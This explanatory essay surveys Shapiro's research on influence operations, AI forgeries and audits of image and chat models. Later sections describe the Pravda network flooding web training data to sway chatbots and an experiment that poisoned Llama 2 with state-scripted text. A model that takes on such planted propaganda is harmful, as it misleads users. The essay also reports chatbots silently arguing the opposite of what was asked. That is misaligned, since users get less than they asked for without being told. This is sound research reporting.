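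Shapiro argued in 2021 that governments keep paying for campaigns because officials in dictatorships risk their fortunes, and possibly their lives, if they tell the boss that an operation failed. In 2025 he added that Russian operatives use performance measures that inflate their impact. This is the agency problem again, because the Kremlin can't easily observe whether an American has changed her mind and so relies on reports from people who need to show success. Claims of success in leaked Russian documents are therefore poor evidence that the operations worked.

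Shapiro told Princeton in 2024 that he expected most social media influence efforts to have little effect, but that there had been "some notable successes" and would be more. In February 2021 he gave a talk at the University of South Carolina called "Russian Information Operations Caused Hate Crimes". That claim is much stronger than anything in the CREST summary, but it carries less weight than his published work because no paper with that title appears on his CV. He also accepts that years of exposure to ideas in the mass media can change important behaviour, including how many children people have and whether they take part in genocide. A foreign campaign could therefore matter if journalists or politicians repeated its material, even if few people saw the original posts.

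Research published in 2026 found that deceptive networks reached at least 37 million US Facebook users in 2020, or about one in nine Americans. Their share of what users saw could still be "tiny", because reach counts people and doesn't measure how much each of them saw. If a typical user saw 100 posts a day and five posts from deceptive networks in the whole year (both numbers invented), about one post in 7,000 came from those networks. A network can also be deceptive without a state behind it, so the figure may cover more than the campaigns in ESOC's catalogue. Even so, it rules out one version of the sceptical argument, that hardly anyone comes across this material. Average exposure can also be small while a minority of users see a great deal of it.

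A Clemson University study found that Russian fabrications can shift what people pay attention to without changing what they believe. A researcher who surveyed beliefs before and after such a campaign would conclude that it had failed, even though its aim may have been to shift attention. Shapiro's own 2019 classification included campaigns that try to shift the agenda. His comparison with political advertising is less reassuring for such campaigns, because a story can crowd out other news without persuading anyone that it is true.

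There is even less evidence on countermeasures. In 2022, Shapiro, Tamar Mitts and Nilima Pisharody found that removing anti-vaccine content affected discussion on social media. In 2025, he and three colleagues found that a change in YouTube's moderation policy had little detectable impact on content denying election results. The two studies cover different platforms, topics and measures, so they are a weak basis for a general rule about moderation.

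### A CERN for the information environment

Shapiro blames much of this uncertainty on how researchers get their data. *Collaborative Models for Understanding Influence Operations* (Shapiro, Nedashkovskaya and Oledan, 2020) explains why the two obvious arrangements fail. Researchers inside a social media company can see only its platform, struggle to keep projects going through constant reorganisations, and find that outsiders distrust their results. Outside academics depend on what the company will release. In 2018 Facebook, several foundations and a group of scholars set up Social Science One to share data safely, but Facebook could not anonymise the detailed records it had promised, and some funders withdrew.

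They recommended organisations that act as intermediaries between the companies and universities, as several do between universities and the US military. The Carnegie Endowment programme that published the paper took money from Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp, though Carnegie gave donors no influence over the findings.

Shapiro's plans had grown by June 2022, when the Carnegie Endowment (2022) and Princeton announced a year-long effort to design an Institute for Research on the Information Environment, with support from Microsoft and three foundations. The information environment is the people, media, platforms and technologies through which a society produces and receives information. The model for the institute was CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of machines that none of their universities could afford.

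In *A CERN Model for Studying the Information Environment* (2022), Alicia Wanless and Shapiro argue for a shared research institute, mostly because the current approach is wasteful. Grants tend to pay for single projects, so each team builds much the same system for collecting and cleaning data, usually with graduate students who have little engineering experience. A shared institute could hire professional engineers and keep representative samples of online activity for everyone to use. Wanless and Shapiro note that in 2021 the Defense Department awarded one company a contract worth nearly $1 billion to counter misinformation, and that a fraction of this money could have paid for a lot of research.

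Democracies would fund the institute through annual contributions scaled to their economies. Technology companies might contribute an endowment and observe the governing council without controlling it.

The comparison with physics is a bit strained. Wanless and Shapiro concede that physicists already agreed on principles when they founded CERN, while researchers in this field still argue over definitions. Physicists also don't need a company's permission to observe what they study. In *Instrumenting the Online Information Environment*, Shapiro (2024) used a more convincing comparison, with the large public systems that measure the economy, education, the environment and public health.

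### The trouble with "misinformation"

In September 2024, Shapiro and Sean Norton published "Why Scholars Should Stop Studying 'Misinformation'" in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent, while disinformation is spread to deceive. Shapiro had called that distinction "really valuable" in 2021. During the pandemic, his team had collected thousands of false stories about COVID-19.

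The CERN proposal already contained some reasons for dropping the category. Wanless and Shapiro warned that online disinformation looks more alarming when researchers study it apart from the other things people read and watch, such as television, where Americans' choices are more polarised than on social media. They also thought research on the whole system could avoid disputes over who decides what is true. In August 2025 experts at CSMaP, a New York University center that studies social media and politics, made the related complaint that the misinformation field had overstated the role of online falsehoods in politics.

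This fits the way ESOC built its catalogue. Calling a post about vaccines "misleading" can depend on who is judging and when, while it is a question of fact, though often a hard one to answer, whether a Russian official runs an American-sounding account. But Shapiro's other research can't avoid such judgements so easily. Several of his recent papers sort websites into reliable and unreliable ones, which someone had to judge. A doctor who wants to know whether false claims put parents off vaccination also has to decide which claims are false, whatever scholars call them.

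### Where the projects stand

Shapiro's largest attempt to measure the effects of influence operations is IMITATE3, a three-year project with Martin Innes of Cardiff University and Tamar Mitts of Columbia. They planned to collect posts as campaigns unfolded, before platforms removed them, and to use surveys and interviews to find out whether audiences changed their views or behaviour. They would examine 2024 elections in more than 100 countries, and begin to fill the gap on conflict zones by studying the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. UKRI, the British research agency, announced funding of up to $3 million for the American team and £2.87 million for the British one in *US and UK collaborating to research misinformation campaigns*.

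The American money came from Minerva, the Defense Department programme that had paid for ESOC's early work on insurgency. In a list dated 24 March 2025, the Department of Defense (2025) marked Princeton's $2.6 million grant for termination, along with dozens of others. A researcher who lost funding wrote in Breaking Defense (2025) that the department had shut down Minerva entirely.

The British half went ahead with money from the Economic and Social Research Council. It held its first workshop in London that June, where Shapiro presented a Princeton study of how much Americans engage with foreign campaigns, according to Cardiff University's *IMITATE3 marks its launch with workshop* (2025).

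Since 2023 Shapiro has led a smaller version of the shared research facility, the Accelerator Initiative at Princeton, which has received $11 million in gifts. Princeton SPIA's *'The Accelerator' Initiative at SPIA Develops Tools* (2026) describes samples of activity from Telegram and YouTube. Nearly 40 people tested the tools in 2025, and by May 2026 a first group of more than a dozen research teams was using them. ESOC is using them to measure engagement with foreign influence campaigns. The university, companies, foundations and private donors fund the initiative. It has no member states, so it lacks the stable public funding that was CERN's main attraction.

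Sampling a platform is hard because a tiny share of the content gets most of the attention. If 1,000 videos out of a million drew nearly all the views, a random sample of 1,000 videos would contain, on average, one of them. The Accelerator's engineers therefore sample popular and obscure material separately. In the run-up to the war with Iran, they collected a large number of Farsi messages from Telegram, which Iran bans but many Iranians use.

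For copyright reasons, the Accelerator keeps YouTube descriptions and comments but not the videos. In 2022, Wanless and Shapiro complained that researchers were reducing videos to transcripts and missing what was on the screen. The Accelerator has not yet solved that problem for YouTube. The team plans to add more platforms and is looking for money to pay for computing.

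## What does he say about AI and disinformation?

Shapiro has published two warnings about AI, neither mainly about foreign influence campaigns. In a 2024 *New York Times* essay, *AI is Coming for the Past, too*, Shapiro and Chris Mattmann worry more about forged historical documents than about fake recordings of living politicians. Mattmann directs a data science group at the University of Southern California.

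Their reasoning starts with watermarks, imperceptible marks that software adds to a file so that people can trace its origin. If companies watermark new content routinely, people will learn to distrust anything without a mark. But older material has none, including genuine photographs, newspapers and property deeds. Watermarking to protect new content would therefore make historical records easier to dispute, just as AI makes good forgeries easy to produce.

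Shapiro and Mattmann propose that AI companies, which have already gathered much of the world's digitised material to train their models, record time-stamped versions of historical documents now. Anyone could then check a suspicious document by comparing its hash, a short code computed from the file, with those in the archive. The archive would not have to publish the documents, which would avoid many of the copyright problems that crippled Google's effort to scan library books. The companies would benefit too, because models trained on AI-generated material get worse.

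This should work well against an altered copy of a known document, such as a doctored page from an old newspaper. It would work less well against an invented letter that someone claims to have found in an attic, because the archive wouldn't contain a genuine newly found letter either. One of the essay's examples, the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, also shows the limits of detection. The *Protocols*, supposedly the minutes of a Jewish conspiracy, appeared in 1903 and were exposed as a forgery in 1921, but the Nazis still used them, and Hamas cited them in its founding covenant in 1988.

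Shapiro wrote *What happens when seeing is no longer believing?* (2025) with Vestal McIntyre for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argue that democracy improves health, strengthens economies and promotes peace because citizens can hold leaders to account and solve problems together, which requires shared facts. They see two trends threatening this over the next decade. People increasingly choose content they agree with, and anyone can make realistic audio, documents, photos and video of things that never happened. The two trends are worse together, since someone who believes a fake that fits their views may never see the correction. Their remedy is reputation, supported by technology such as records of where a file came from (content provenance).

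The later article is gloomier than the 2024 essay, which was fairly hopeful about spotting fakes of current events. The article is also in slight tension with Shapiro's October 2025 talk. According to CREST, he told his audience not to "buy the hype", because a possible effect may still not matter much. He can hold both views, since the talk was about campaigns that researchers have measured and the article is a forecast. But part of the forecast is based on what the technology can do, the kind of evidence he warned against in the talk.

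### What image generators allowed in 2024

In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) tested how easily an ordinary person could have made a fake political image. They ran an audit, sending the platforms a planned set of requests and measuring what came back.

The researchers collected headlines from 31 reliable and unreliable news sites and chose 25 for each of eight politicians, swapping in a politician's name when there were too few headlines about them. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn each headline into a request for a photograph, then reword it to make a second version. They sent the 400 requests to three image generators every week for 18 weeks, from August to November 2024. Using headlines kept the requests close to what Americans were arguing about, while earlier audits had mostly tried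 a few prompts about election conspiracies.

OpenAI's DALL·E 3 service blocked 17.04% of the requests, Stability AI blocked 14.76% and StarryAI blocked none. OpenAI's rate is close to Stability AI's, but it understates how hard it was to get a picture of a particular candidate, because OpenAI also rewrote requests before passing them to the image model. Only 1% of the rewritten requests still contained a politician's name. A request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail, for example, became one for an unnamed "Caucasian male politician".

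Stability AI blocked almost no requests until late October. It then blocked about 64% of them and kept blocking at a high rate until two weeks after the election, with no clear change in its published policy. An audit in mid-October would have found almost none of the safeguards that were in place a week later.

Greene and colleagues did not study what people made with these tools. They also left out open-source models, which skilled users can run without safeguards. They reasoned that ordinary users spread most misleading political content and that few of them could set up such a model. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, supported the project.

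### Will a chatbot argue either side?

Greene and Shapiro then applied the method to large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots. Their study is a chapter in a 2025 report from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. They used 50 news headlines from June 2025 to generate 264 opinion questions, such as whether Trump's tariffs could destabilise Europe's economy. They asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 to answer each question once with yes and once with no, and to write a social media post for each side.

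No model refused any request, and more than 90% of the direct answers took the side requested. The posts did so less often. When asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 each argued "yes" 22% of the time, while Gemini took the requested side 97% of the time and Grok 94%. When asked to argue against free speech, GPT-4o defended it in four of the five cases. DeepSeek would not write that China was destabilising the Middle East by supplying Iran with missile materials.

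Greene and Shapiro call this "soft moderation" and attribute it largely to companies' design choices. That explanation seems to fit DeepSeek's answer about China, but other cases are less clear. DeepSeek also would not write that event organisers worry too much about safety, which is hard to imagine as a company policy. The instructions for the posts were complicated, and the two models that switched sides most were also the oldest of the four, so they may sometimes have lost track of the task. GPT-4o also did the scoring, with 89% accuracy when checked against human coders. Greene and Shapiro recommend running each question several times, which would help to separate policy from accident.

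Google has funded Shapiro's work on AI risks, and its Gemini model did best at writing the posts. The report credits two foundations and Vanderbilt, but not Google, for support. The questions are public, so sceptics can rerun the test.

### Propaganda written with AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a Russia-linked propaganda site before and after it started using generative AI. The site produced more disinformation afterwards, and in a survey experiment the newer articles were as persuasive as the older ones. This extended an earlier laboratory finding to a real propaganda site. Stanford HAI (2024) had reported that articles by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, were nearly as persuasive as real foreign propaganda on the same six topics.

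Shapiro thinks influence campaigns have small effects mostly because few people see them, and cheaper articles do not by themselves bring readers. But using AI to write the articles may make a campaign easier to run, because a manager who replaces writers with software has fewer subordinates to supervise. This eases the agency problem that Shapiro found in terrorist groups.

The articles might have an effect even if no one reads them. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a group of pro-Kremlin sites known as the Pravda network has used AI to help publish millions of propaganda pieces, almost certainly to influence chatbots. DFRLab found the network's content in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that AI developers use as training data. Models could therefore have learned from it, but the finding doesn't show how often they repeat it.

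### How often do chatbots repeat propaganda?

Not very often, according to Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*. Their program samples documented state propaganda and news items, generates questions from them, and puts the questions to five prominent models. It then checks each answer for three things:

- arguments that match a known Kremlin narrative
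- the Kremlin's version of an event without any corrective context
- citations of known propaganda outlets

They found "substantially lower rates" of propaganda-aligned answers and citations than earlier work would suggest, though they give no figures in the abstract. Such answers were particularly rare when the questions resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine. The paper dates from May 2026, and companies have released newer models since. According to Shapiro's *Working Papers* page, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has asked for a revised version.

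Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier tests for using few questions, not explaining how they wrote them, and ignoring the uncertainty in models' answers. A small test may rank chatbots largely by luck, because a chatbot that fails on a quarter of all questions of some kind could easily fail on anywhere from 3 to 12 in a set of 30.

Several organisations have reported much higher rates. Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (2025) summarises audits by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells AI developers data for blocking false claims. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026). The broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots with NewsGuard for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses disinformation risks, commissioned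 a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

| Test | Subject of the questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard 2024, from Sadeghi | False stories from one Russian operation | Repeating the story | 31.75% |
| FDD, late 2025 | Wars in Gaza and Ukraine, tensions over Taiwan | Citing any state-aligned outlet | 57% |
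| NPR, July 2026 | 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran | Failing to debunk the story fully | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Contested topics with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating a contested or false claim | 70–71% |

These rates measure different things. FDD counted citations, and its researchers acknowledge that the answers were often more balanced than the sources. They ended every prompt with "Cite your sources" and slanted about two-thirds of the questions towards one side. They also classed Qatari-funded Al Jazeera, the third most cited source overall, as state-aligned propaganda. Without it, the total would probably be much lower. FDD's results for neutral questions about Ukraine are more comparable with Greene and Shapiro's work, and 20% of those questions, still a large share, produced citations of Pravda or the Russian state news agency TASS.

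The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining difference. NewsGuard's 2024 prompts came from stories spread by John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who now works for the Kremlin's cause. Sadeghi reports that chatbots did well on heavily covered events such as the massacre in Bucha but struggled with data voids, subjects with almost no reliable information. GDI chose its topics because they were data voids.

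For example, if a chatbot repeated propaganda on 40% of questions about data voids and 1% of other questions, a tester who asked only about data voids would report a rate of 40%. But if only one question in 20 concerned a data void, the chatbot's overall rate would be about 3%.

The wording of questions also affects the results. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found in 2025 that chatbots cited Russian sources for 11% of neutral questions, 18% of biased ones and 24% of manipulative ones, as The Insider reports. The failure rate also depends on how answers are scored. In a July 2026 test of claims from r-FBI, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, Euronews (2026) reports that 16.6% of answers could serve propaganda interests, and another 30.9% addressed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions. The failure rate is 17% if only the first group counts as failures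 and 48% if both do.

Google made a similar complaint about NPR's questions, calling them "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That is a fair reason not to treat the results as an average user's experience, but it doesn't affect NPR's comparison with search engines, which were given the same questions. This comparison is NPR's most useful finding because it helps people choose between a chatbot and a search engine better than any single rate does. Chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did worse.

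Unusual questions can't explain everything either. In his October 2025 talk, Shapiro said that models did not consistently repeat Russian propaganda even when the questions came from the propaganda itself. He added that GPT tends to give equivocal answers when evidence is scarce, which should make it harder to manipulate. GDI's results suggest that not all models do this, because the two models it tested repeated contested or false claims most of the time on subjects with very little reliable coverage. GPT was not one of them, so both findings could be right.

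### What the low rates might miss

On 20 October 2026 an online video falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day. Almost 24 hours after it appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the claim. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, the Russian group behind the false stories in NewsGuard's 2024 audit. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

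The Talarico story points to a likely weakness in Greene and Shapiro's method, though one false story cannot establish a rate and nobody has reported how many people asked a chatbot about him. They sample propaganda that someone has already documented, and by then there is often a rebuttal online for a chatbot to find. NPR's test has the same weakness, since NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story in it. A chatbot could do well on both and still repeat a new lie in the last days of a campaign, when voters have little time to learn that it is false.

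Language may be a larger gap. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, showed that text scripted by the Chinese state appears in training data, and that commercial models are more positive about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. To test whether such text could cause the difference, they trained Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, on 64,000 state-scripted documents. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model answered yes before this training and that China "is a democratic country" afterwards, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*.

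Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The comparison shows only a correlation, but the Llama 2 experiment provides a plausible cause. An English-language audit would not detect the pattern, and Shapiro has called for large multilingual audits in the public interest. His catalogue of influence efforts would not capture it either, because it excludes openly state-run media.
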